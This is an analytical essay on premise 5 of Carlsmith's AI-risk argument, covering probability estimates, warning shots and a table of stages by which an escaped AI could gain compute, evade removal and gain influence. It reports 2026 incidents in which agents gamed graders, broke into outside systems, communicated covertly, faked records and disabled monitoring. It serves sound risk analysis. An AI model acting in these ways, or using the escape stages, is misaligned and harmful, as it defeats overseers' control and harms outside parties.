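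| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | 4 and 5 together | Comment most relevant to premise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 98% | 86% | Useful warnings may never come, and people would respond badly |
| Soares (rough guesses) | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | Few systems could do this much damage but no worse |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 70% | 9% | Warnings and feedback would probably prevent premise 4 |
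| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 95% | 72% | The report gives too little weight to problems with many actors |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | No answer | 71% | His main objections are to earlier premises |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 98% | 40% | Early warnings should be a separate step |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 90% | 40% | Much depends on the balance between aligned and misaligned AI |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 80% | 20% | High-impact failures are somewhat easier to avoid |
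| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 40% | 95% | 26% | Correction may work, but things would already look dire |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 75% | 15% | Accidental disempowerment is hard to picture without a dramatic disaster |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 50% | 13% | Rival AI systems and control of computing power make correction fairly easy |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.15% | Disempowerment probably wouldn't be permanent |
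| Anonymous 2 | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 1% | Human misuse of AI might provide the warnings |

Soares's main answer was a single 95% for the last three premises together. He also gave separate figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, but called them off the cuff. Including his figure for premise 5 raises the median from 50% to 57%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

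On premises 4 and 5 together, however, the median without Soares is 20%, below Carlsmith's 26%. The typical reviewer was therefore more pessimistic than Carlsmith about premise 5 but slightly more optimistic about the two steps combined.

Some of the answers use different definitions. Aschenbrenner told Open Philanthropy that his 20% mostly counted catastrophic disempowerment and left out cases where the AI in charge was only subtly misaligned. His figure would presumably have been higher under Carlsmith's broader definition, and he said he would then have given premise 6 less than 50%. Anonymous 2 may have misunderstood premise 6.

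Reviewers can also agree on the overall probability of catastrophe but disagree about these two steps. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both put the overall probability at about 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but a 71% chance that premises 4 and 5 would both hold if the first three did. Anonymous 1 gave a 90% chance that APS systems would be possible, but only a 9% chance for the same two steps. Evidence that powerful AI was coming soon should therefore raise Wallace's overall estimate far more than Anonymous 1's.

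### How premises 4 and 5 trade off

Reviewers who expect people to stop misaligned AI may give a low probability to either premise, depending on when they expect it to happen. Anonymous 1 expects people to stop it before it has done a trillion dollars of damage, and so gives premise 4 10%. If people fail to do that, Anonymous 1 sees much less reason to trust them to stop it later, and so gives premise 5 90%. Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 because he finds damage on the scale of climate change quite plausible, but he expects people to stop the systems after that.

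Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner give almost the same chance that a world in which the first three premises are true will end in catastrophe. Multiplying each reviewer's answers to the last three premises gives 6.3% for Anonymous 1 and 6.5% for Aschenbrenner, although they differ widely on premise 5, which one puts at 90% and the other at 20%.

Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner both put the probability of catastrophe at about 6%. If they learned that AI systems had just caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, Anonymous 1's estimate would rise to 63%, but Aschenbrenner's would rise only to 10%. This difference matters because premise 5 assumes that such damage has occurred.

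The trillion-dollar threshold also affects how people divide their doubts between premises 4 and 5. Soares said a trillion dollars isn't that much these days and was happy to use ten trillion instead. Raising the threshold would make premise 4 less likely and premise 5 more likely. The probability of both premises together would hardly change if disempowerment would nearly always involve more than ten trillion dollars of damage.

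Comparing people's answers to premise 5 alone is therefore risky. Garfinkel's preference for a single estimate makes sense for finding the total risk, but we still need a separate estimate for premise 5 to decide what to believe after a disaster.

### What premise 5 does to the total

To see how much premise 5 matters, we can vary its probability and keep Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities for the other five premises. Those five multiply to about 12.8%, so the total is about 12.8% times the probability we give premise 5.

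| Probability of premise 5 | Who gave it | Total with Carlsmith's other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Thorstad | 0.06% |
| 5% | Superforecasters' final median | 0.6% |
| 20% | Aschenbrenner | 2.6% |
| 40% | Carlsmith | 5.1% |
| 50% | Median of the eleven reviewers | 6.4% |
| 95% | Kokotajlo | 12.2% |

The totals in the table differ by a factor of 190, and nearly all of that spread comes from low answers. A very low probability for premise 5 could reduce Carlsmith's 5% total almost to zero, while a probability of 100% would raise it only to 12.8%.

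Reviewers with very high totals must therefore disagree with Carlsmith about other premises too. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, though he gave an overall probability of 65%. Replacing his 95% for premise 5 with Carlsmith's 40% would still leave a product of 18%, more than three times Carlsmith's total.

### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and make their own forecasts. Twenty-one did so, including ten AI experts.

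The superforecasters first worked alone, in 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other's views, and other superforecasters added their own forecasts. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | First-round median | Final median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
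| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High impact | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In the final round, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises. Their medians for these multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. Premise 5 contributes the most to this gap, because their median is an eighth of his, compared with about two-fifths for each of premises 4 and 6.

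The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves about when people would stop the AI. One gave 2% to premise 4 and 50% to premise 5, for a product of 1%. Another gave 60% to premise 4 and 1% to premise 5, for a product of 0.6%. In the first round, answers to premise 5 ranged from 0% to 70%.

Superforecasters with and without AI expertise gave similar answers about premise 5, with first-round medians of 13.5% and 10% respectively. But for premise 6, the AI experts' median was 20%, while the others' median was 95%, the same as Carlsmith's answer. Both groups were small, and some of the experts may have read the question differently.

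The six final medians multiply to 0.2%, although the median overall probability was 1%. This difference doesn't necessarily mean anyone made a mistake, because the medians can come from different people and their product may not match anyone's overall estimate. Suppose three people each estimate two steps. The first gives 10% and 80%, the second 20% and 20%, and the third 80% and 10%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying these medians gives 4%. But the three people's overall estimates are 8%, 4% and 8%, so the median overall estimate is 8%.

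In the first round, the difference went the other way, as the medians multiply to 0.9%, three times the median total of 0.3%. Between the rounds, the medians for the last three premises all fell while the overall probability rose. The group also changed, so these shifts don't show that individual forecasters became more optimistic about those premises and more pessimistic about the result.

Some people may also have ignored the condition that the earlier premises were true. One AI expert gave 7%, 5% and 6% for premises 4, 5 and 6, and then 5% overall, but multiplying the expert's six answers gives less than 0.01%. The answers make much more sense if the 5% for premise 5 was the overall chance that AI would disempower humanity, rather than the chance that it would do so after causing a trillion dollars of damage. If several people did this, the median for premise 5 is too low.

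The superforecasters gave a higher estimate on a separate question, which assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that loss of control of it would cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. For comparison, dividing their overall 1% by their 80% for premise 1 gives about 1.3%. The two figures needn't conflict, because the separate question covers another 130 years and the superforecasters thought AGI was only half as likely as APS systems by 2070. But citing only the 1% as their view of AI risk would leave out the 6% estimate.

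Carlsmith said the results had moved him somewhat, but not heavily. He hadn't found the written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. His estimate also already took into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

Carlsmith's caution about the superforecasters' record is reasonable. Election forecasters find out within months how good their predictions were, but nobody can score a forecast of premise 5 until AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage, which may never happen. However, his own 40% has no track record behind it. The superforecasters' answers are a good reason to be less confident in 40%, even if they aren't a good reason to adopt 5%.

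### Why discussion hasn't settled it

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt to find out why people disagree. In April and May 2023, the organisers brought together 11 people sceptical of existential risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. The project followed a tournament in which the superforecasters' median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was about 2%, while domain experts' median was 12%.

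Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, note that months of structured discussion between opposing experts produced little convergence. To look for the causes of disagreement without bringing anyone together, they used several language models to break down arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find where these conflicted.

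The conflicts were mainly over forecasts and claims about causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves, as they have with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks people wouldn't get a second chance after an existential failure. Whether people could recover from failures is close to the question in premise 5.

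This suggests that better evidence about how AI systems fail, and how people respond, could at least help those who haven't made up their minds. But podcast guests aren't representative of experts, and Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in public, which may not be their actual reasons, and didn't judge whose arguments were better.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thinks Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5% is low partly because Carlsmith split the argument into many steps. Anyone who does this, tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each step and multiplies the results will get a small number, whatever the claim is. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Soares calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy* and worries that it mostly explains Carlsmith's 5%, which lies between these two figures.

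The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast for Donald Trump. Silver divided the route to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each one, and multiplied those chances to get about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. The stages weren't independent, because whatever helped him through the early ones was likely to help him through the later ones too.

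The same thing could happen with premises 4 and 5. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies would handle misaligned AI competently. If they do, the chance of a trillion dollars of damage is 10%, and the chance that this damage then grows into disempowerment is also 10%. If they don't, these chances are 90% and 70%.

Premise 4 then has a probability of 50%. Nine out of ten cases in which the damage occurs are cases of incompetence, where premise 5 has a probability of 70%. In the other cases, its probability is 10%. The weighted average for premise 5 is therefore 64%, and the probability of both premises is 32%. A simple average would give 40% for premise 5 and 20% for both.

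Soares advises making the later probabilities much more extreme when the earlier steps would reveal so much about the world. Carlsmith partly agreed and said he was considering changing his answer to premise 5 to reflect a stronger connection between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment. But as the earlier calculation shows, this change alone couldn't raise his total above 12.8%. To explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, the fallacy would have to affect several of Carlsmith's other answers too.

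Carlsmith also defended using several steps, since some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning. He thought AI catastrophe had at least two or three separate parts, since people have to build the AI, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. If a hidden factor connects the steps, he would rather make that factor a premise, such as a very fast take-off or a generally incompetent response from civilization. But he saw little reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when powerful AI arrives.

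Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument makes catastrophe depend on six things all going wrong, so that any one of them going right is enough to avoid it. He thought an argument for survival should also list everything that has to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community. If these had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. He stressed that these weren't his own numbers.

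Carlsmith found the example helpful but didn't accept that all three conditions were necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance. If the conditions aren't all necessary, multiplying their probabilities makes survival look less likely than it is. The choice of steps in Carlsmith's original argument creates a similar problem, because multiplying the probabilities of its six premises leaves out catastrophes that don't fit all six.

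Another reviewer, Garfinkel, was surprised that multiplying his answers gave only a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased his answer downwards, even if the argument does need that many. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters an extra question about the fallacy, which gave them a reason to check their totals.

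Hindsight can also make the steps look less reasonable than they were. In a later online discussion, a critic mocked Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Another participant pointed out that premise 2 is about strong incentives to build APS systems, a much more specific claim, and the critic accepted the correction. The other participant still thought that Carlsmith's report suffered from the fallacy.

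### An argument that puts the doubt elsewhere

The philosopher Leonard Dung divides the argument differently. His five premises concern what will happen by 2100:

1. Humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI, someone will.
3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version.
4. If there is a misaligned version, some such AI will try to disempower humanity.
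5. If it tries, it will succeed.

Dung counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. Having some chance of success is not enough. In the same sense, Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating Dung at chess because Carlsen would win if he tried. This definition makes the fifth premise almost true by definition. About the only way the premise could be false is if the AI tries too late to succeed by 2100.

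This doesn't make human disempowerment any more likely. Suppose misaligned APS systems will certainly try to take power and have a 40% chance of succeeding against the people and other AI systems opposing them. Carlsmith's argument includes the 40% in premise 5, while Dung's moves the question of whether they would succeed to the first premise, as part of whether these systems count as capable at all.

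Dung's first premise depends on what defences people will have, as well as on how intelligent AI could become by the end of the century. The same AI might be capable of taking over a world with badly protected computers and automated armies, but not one with good security and people in charge of the weapons. Someone who reads the premise as a question about intelligence alone might overlook this and give it 95%.

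Dung argues that even AI that outperforms humans at only some important tasks could often be capable in this sense. It could think faster than people, never get tired and run as many copies. Someone who doubts premise 5 can accept that these advantages are real and still think that humans with good tools would win.

Someone can also consistently give Dung's first premise a high probability and Carlsmith's premise 5 a low one. Dung allows 30 more years, and his AI can be as powerful as anything people could build in that time. Carlsmith's premise 5 is about the misaligned systems that people actually deploy, which might be much weaker. Someone could think that superintelligence would easily defeat humanity, but that the first AI systems to cause a trillion dollars of damage would not. To assess Dung's argument, they would then have to ask whether people who survived those earlier systems would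 still build something stronger.

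## Whether early failures would lead people to stop later ones

People who had just survived a dangerous AI might refuse to build a stronger one, or at least be much more careful if they did. They might even learn this before anything terrible happened, from early cases of misaligned power-seeking in systems weak enough for people to correct, which Carlsmith calls *warning shots*.

Carlsmith quotes Garfinkel's hopeful 2020 version of the argument. If AI improves gradually and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then have time to work on solutions, and presumably wouldn't keep building systems that fail in the same alarming way.

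Weak systems will probably misbehave first, because they are worse at judging what they can get away with. Researchers can also provoke misbehavior in a closed test environment. Each failure gives companies and regulators a reason to act, so the world should be better prepared when stronger systems arrive.

### Carlsmith's three doubts

Carlsmith thinks it would be too optimistic to rely on early failures leading people to stop later ones, even if AI improves slowly. For one thing, people can notice a problem without solving it. Alignment may be too hard to solve even with extra attention, and some fixes, such as penalising the lies that developers detect, may only hide the problem.

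He also expects warnings to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not alignment improves. Suppose the number of known incidents falls from 100 one year to ten the next. Developers may have fixed 90% of the problem, or the systems may have learned to avoid 90% of the situations in which people catch them, and people couldn't tell which from the count alone. They might even conclude that the earlier systems misbehaved because they weren't intelligent enough, and that making systems more intelligent would solve the problem.

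Finally, some developers might carry on despite early failures, because they think the risk is low or are willing to accept it for profit or power. Carlsmith can imagine a time when every reasonably cautious developer knows that the best AI agents would seek power in realistic circumstances, but people use them anyway.

A worldwide panic might restrain careless developers. But people wouldn't learn how to align an AI from it, and unnoticed failures couldn't cause a panic.

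### Frightening enough, but too weak to win

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner described how a warning might go well. A particularly scary AI goes wrong, people shut it down, and a moratorium on such systems follows while researchers use narrower AI to work on alignment. Carlsmith agreed that weaker AI could help a lot with alignment, but he thought a global moratorium was a lot to ask. The AI would have to be capable enough to scare the world into halting a hugely profitable industry, yet not capable enough to succeed, and he suspected this was "a narrow band".

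Soares makes the same argument more strongly in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He expects AI abilities to jump, so he thinks developers might pass through the whole band in a weekend. On his view, trillion-dollar warnings would hardly ever happen, so how people would respond to one wouldn't matter much.

Carlsmith replied with an example of a warning he thinks people would take seriously. In it, a rogue AI crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people, and the survivors regain control only by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He could easily imagine research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb each other's largest computing clusters. Soares accepted that this disaster might change people's minds, but thought an AI was very unlikely to have just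 the right level of ability to cause it.

How likely this is depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the band. Suppose that, on some scale of capability, an AI's attempt to take over becomes frightening enough at 100 and succeeds at 200, and that developers finish a new model every four months. If capability doubles every year, about three models will fall inside the band. If it doubles every month, each model will be 16 times as capable as the last, and there is only about a one-in-four chance that any model will fall inside the band.

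Even a model inside the band provides no warning unless it tries to take power and fails, and one with good judgement would wait.

But people can widen the range of capability in which an AI's attempt to gain power would fail but still alarm them enough to act. Better defences raise the level of capability an AI needs to succeed, and a more nervous public will react to smaller incidents. Several medium-sized failures might also prompt the same response as one enormous one. The argument is most convincing if AI improves very fast and people ignore any failure that doesn't kill many people.

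A narrow band also makes premise 5 more likely if a single system did the trillion dollars of damage, because that system can probably do much worse. This wouldn't follow if thousands of weak systems had done the damage together.

### Technologies that people did and didn't restrain

Carlsmith gives nuclear power and human cloning as hopeful examples, and tentatively adds chemical weapons, which armies used less in the Second World War than in the First. When Soares claimed that civilization wastes every warning it gets, Carlsmith pointed to the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which turned many people against nuclear power even though they were far smaller disasters than Covid-19. He thinks that this reaction may have done more harm than good, but that the same excess of caution could be useful with AI.

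His main example on the other side is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. The problem has kept getting worse, partly because so many people would have to act and many of them profit from not acting.

Soares prefers the example of Covid-19, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. He predicted in 2021 that the world still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He argued that only a handful of academics defend this research, while enormous businesses would defend AI, so if people can't stop the research, they have little chance of stopping AI. Carlsmith found this argument fairly compelling.

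Covid-19 is an imperfect test, though, because people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. It was a clear warning about pandemics, but not about this kind of research. An AI disaster might be much easier to trace to its cause. Carlsmith notes that harm from AI could also be easier to trace than harm from climate change, since it might be sudden and direct.

How hard each technology was to give up seems to explain much of the difference between these cases. Countries that gave up nuclear reactors could burn coal or gas instead, and hardly anyone stood to get rich from cloning people, but fossil fuels were useful to nearly everyone. The incentives to develop AI look more like those for fossil fuels, though AI failures could be as dramatic as a reactor accident. The nuclear example is also of limited use for assessing premise 5. Some countries turned away from reactors,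 while others, including China, kept building them. That was enough to slow the industry, but stopping dangerous AI might require nearly everyone who can build it to hold back.

### Two break-ins in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of their hacking ability. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later spent six days at the company studying what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

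Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated grader would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool this grader. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's grader did not check methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

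A different OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government statistics portal in June. The portal was for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

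| | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 700 agents, over roughly two and a half days | One agent |
| Apparent motive | To learn how a grader would mark a test | To find data for a research task |
| How people discovered it | Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring | OpenAI's review of old training and test runs, nearly two months later |
| How it ended | Many of the agents' runs finished; Hugging Face closed the security flaws and rebuilt the affected machines | Nobody intervened; OpenAI found no sign that the agent kept its access |
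| Known damage | Stolen credentials and access to some private data, including five customer datasets | Access to non-public data and program files, but no known access to personal records |

The figure of five datasets comes from Hugging Face, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent might also have compromised three other Australian government systems.

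Neither break-in came near the trillion dollars in premise 4. Even $100 million, probably far too high an estimate for the Hugging Face attack, would be a ten-thousandth of that. The agents also did not have to pay for or maintain the computers they ran on.

However, people corrected these failures slowly and partly by luck. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded a piece of shared software, the security team blocked one of the agents' known routes. It later rebuilt the system, which happened to delete the agents' messages. But the leaders of the response didn't know what the messages meant, and OpenAI restarted its tests. By July 8, the agents had found a new way to communicate and were back on the internet.

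According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an OpenAI engineer said that staff didn't realise the models had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. By then the attack had died down. Wijk and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of useful results and to many agents, including the main coordinators, reaching the end of their runs. Other agents then gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI before the company began stopping the tests on July 19.

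Hugging Face did better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to detect the attack and then reconstruct it in hours instead of days, from more than 17,000 recorded events. But the safety filters on the commercial models they tried first couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked their requests, so they had to use a freely downloadable model instead.

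In Australia, 83 days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's first email about it. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for nearly 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Other developers and testers have had similar problems. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthropic's models hacked outside companies in three cases, after a contractor mistakenly gave them internet access. At the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented several people to try to get malicious code into a public software project. OpenAI's agents also took over an old German wiki to exchange messages. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they reached many other sites.

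### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Some people think "rogue" is the wrong word. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says it unhelpfully treats software as human, which makes for good headlines but hides important issues. In Science Media Centre's *Expert Reaction*, the computer scientist Albert Zomaya says the phrase wrongly suggests that the system developed a motive of its own. The developers had given it a hard hacking task and removed some of its usual restrictions, and it pursued that task far beyond where it was supposed to.

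OpenAI's findings mostly support Zomaya's description. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software around the model, attempts to break into infrastructure were over 100 times less common.

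But not all the agents were simply following instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A few refused to take part, so the instructions didn't automatically produce the behaviour.

Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking requires only that an AI gains power in ways its designers didn't intend because of a problem with its objectives. An agent that steals passwords to do better on a test seems to fit, even if Zomaya's reading of the break-ins is right. That reading matters more for deciding what to do next, because if impossible tasks and missing safeguards caused most of the trouble, developers can fix a lot of it with ordinary engineering.

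### What people said and what they changed

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and made substantial changes. It locked away the model mostly responsible. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also began requiring automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. If the monitoring raises a very serious alarm, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

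These measures took OpenAI time and money, but they didn't stop it from building stronger AI. It released GPT-6 Astra in the autumn and announced the next version in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In October, OpenAI also reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

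Disclosure improved only under pressure. OpenAI had known about the German wiki for weeks before outside researchers revealed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was similar to ones it had already shared. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary reporting wasn't enough and that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events.

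On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without proper safeguards, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

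Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total no more than $400,000. He also wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Those orders could matter far more than the penalties. The lawsuit won't force OpenAI to do anything until a court rules or the two sides settle.

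Many people in the industry have asked for something broader. A week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

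In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning big companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Others doubt Anthropic's restraint. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also pointed out that in February, before these break-ins, Anthropic had dropped its commitments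 to pause unilaterally.

New AI laws look more likely than before, but the main proposals have not been enacted. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

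### Which predictions the events support

Garfinkel's hopeful argument was right about the order of events. AI systems failed openly while the damage was still small, outsiders studied the failures in detail, and many people took them seriously. Soares had expected people to dismiss such failures by saying the system was too stupid to know better. Instead, OpenAI blamed its own training and safeguards, and some of the most powerful people in the industry asked for regulation.

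Carlsmith's first doubt also looks justified. OpenAI's repairs in early July dealt with one route but not with the agents' tendency to look for others, so the problem returned within days. This is only one case, and the people making the repairs didn't know what they were dealing with, but people responding to early failures will often be in that position.

The evidence that warnings will become rarer is less direct. Investigators could learn so much partly because the agents were trying to deceive an automated grader rather than people. But about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, mostly obvious experiments, and the same methods could mislead a human reader. Fortune reports that OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer Astra model could reveal substantially less about misbehaviour than before. A year with few warnings after this one would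 therefore be less reassuring than it sounds.

The record is mixed on whether developers would continue after early failures. OpenAI paused some of its most important work but released stronger models within months, and competition still gives each company a good reason not to stop alone.

The narrow-band argument remains almost untested, because these agents were nowhere near taking over. The reaction suggests that people can become alarmed long before the damage reaches a trillion dollars, which makes the band wider than Soares assumed. But a lawsuit and some proposed laws are much less than the worldwide halt he and Carlsmith were discussing.

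Premise 5 assumes that the trillion dollars of damage occurs, so a strong response to these events now would mostly be a reason to doubt premise 4. It would also bear on premise 5 if it left something useful behind, such as inspectors who already worked inside AI companies and officials with the legal power to stop a training run.

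## Whether an uncontained AI could sustain itself and grow

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense. To outlast its developer's efforts to stop it, an AI would need computers that the developer couldn't switch off, a way to pay for them, and eventually enough power in the physical world to keep them working. Stories about AI takeover often skip the several stages between an AI escaping and winning.

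| Stage | What the AI would need | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving its developer's control | A copy of itself elsewhere, or a way to run unsupervised on the developer's machines | Security around the model's files, and staff who notice unusual activity |
| Obtaining computing power and money | Servers large enough to run it, and income or stolen funds | Identity checks, fraud detection and a shortage of suitable chips |
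| Avoiding removal | Hidden copies, or new ones to replace those it loses | Owners who notice strange bills or traffic, software updates and shutdowns |
| Multiplying or improving | More servers than it loses, and far more again to train a better model | Limited chips and electricity |
| Influencing physical systems and people | Access to factories, laboratories or weapons, or people who will act for it | Manual controls, disconnected equipment and people who refuse |

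An AI could fail at any of these stages, or skip some if people had already put it in charge of a company's data centres.

There is much more evidence about the early stages than the late ones, and most of it is weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as persuasion, strategic deception and the ability to replicate. Three researchers rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to, covered all of it and would generalise to real use. They graded the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of its probability. They graded the evidence for replication lower, as "speculative", because the two studies of it conflict.

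None of the 19 studies scored highly for how well its results generalise to real use. For the most dangerous abilities this may never change, since no responsible researcher would release an AI onto the internet to see whether it survives. The review also covers only models up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

### Getting out and finding somewhere to run

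An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte, and sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours. A developer who watches or limits outgoing traffic would have a fair chance of noticing the transfer.

The AI could also stay where it is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of "rogue deployments", in which agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. METR thought that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very robust.

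An open-weight model leaves its developer's control on release, because anyone can download it and the developer can't recall it. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI found such models about seven months behind the leading closed ones on a simulated network attack. If the gap stayed the same, the abilities of the best models of late 2026 would be freely available by mid-2027. In an earlier comparison, AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps. A downloaded model starts out under its user's control, so it would become uncontained only if the user released it or lost control of it.

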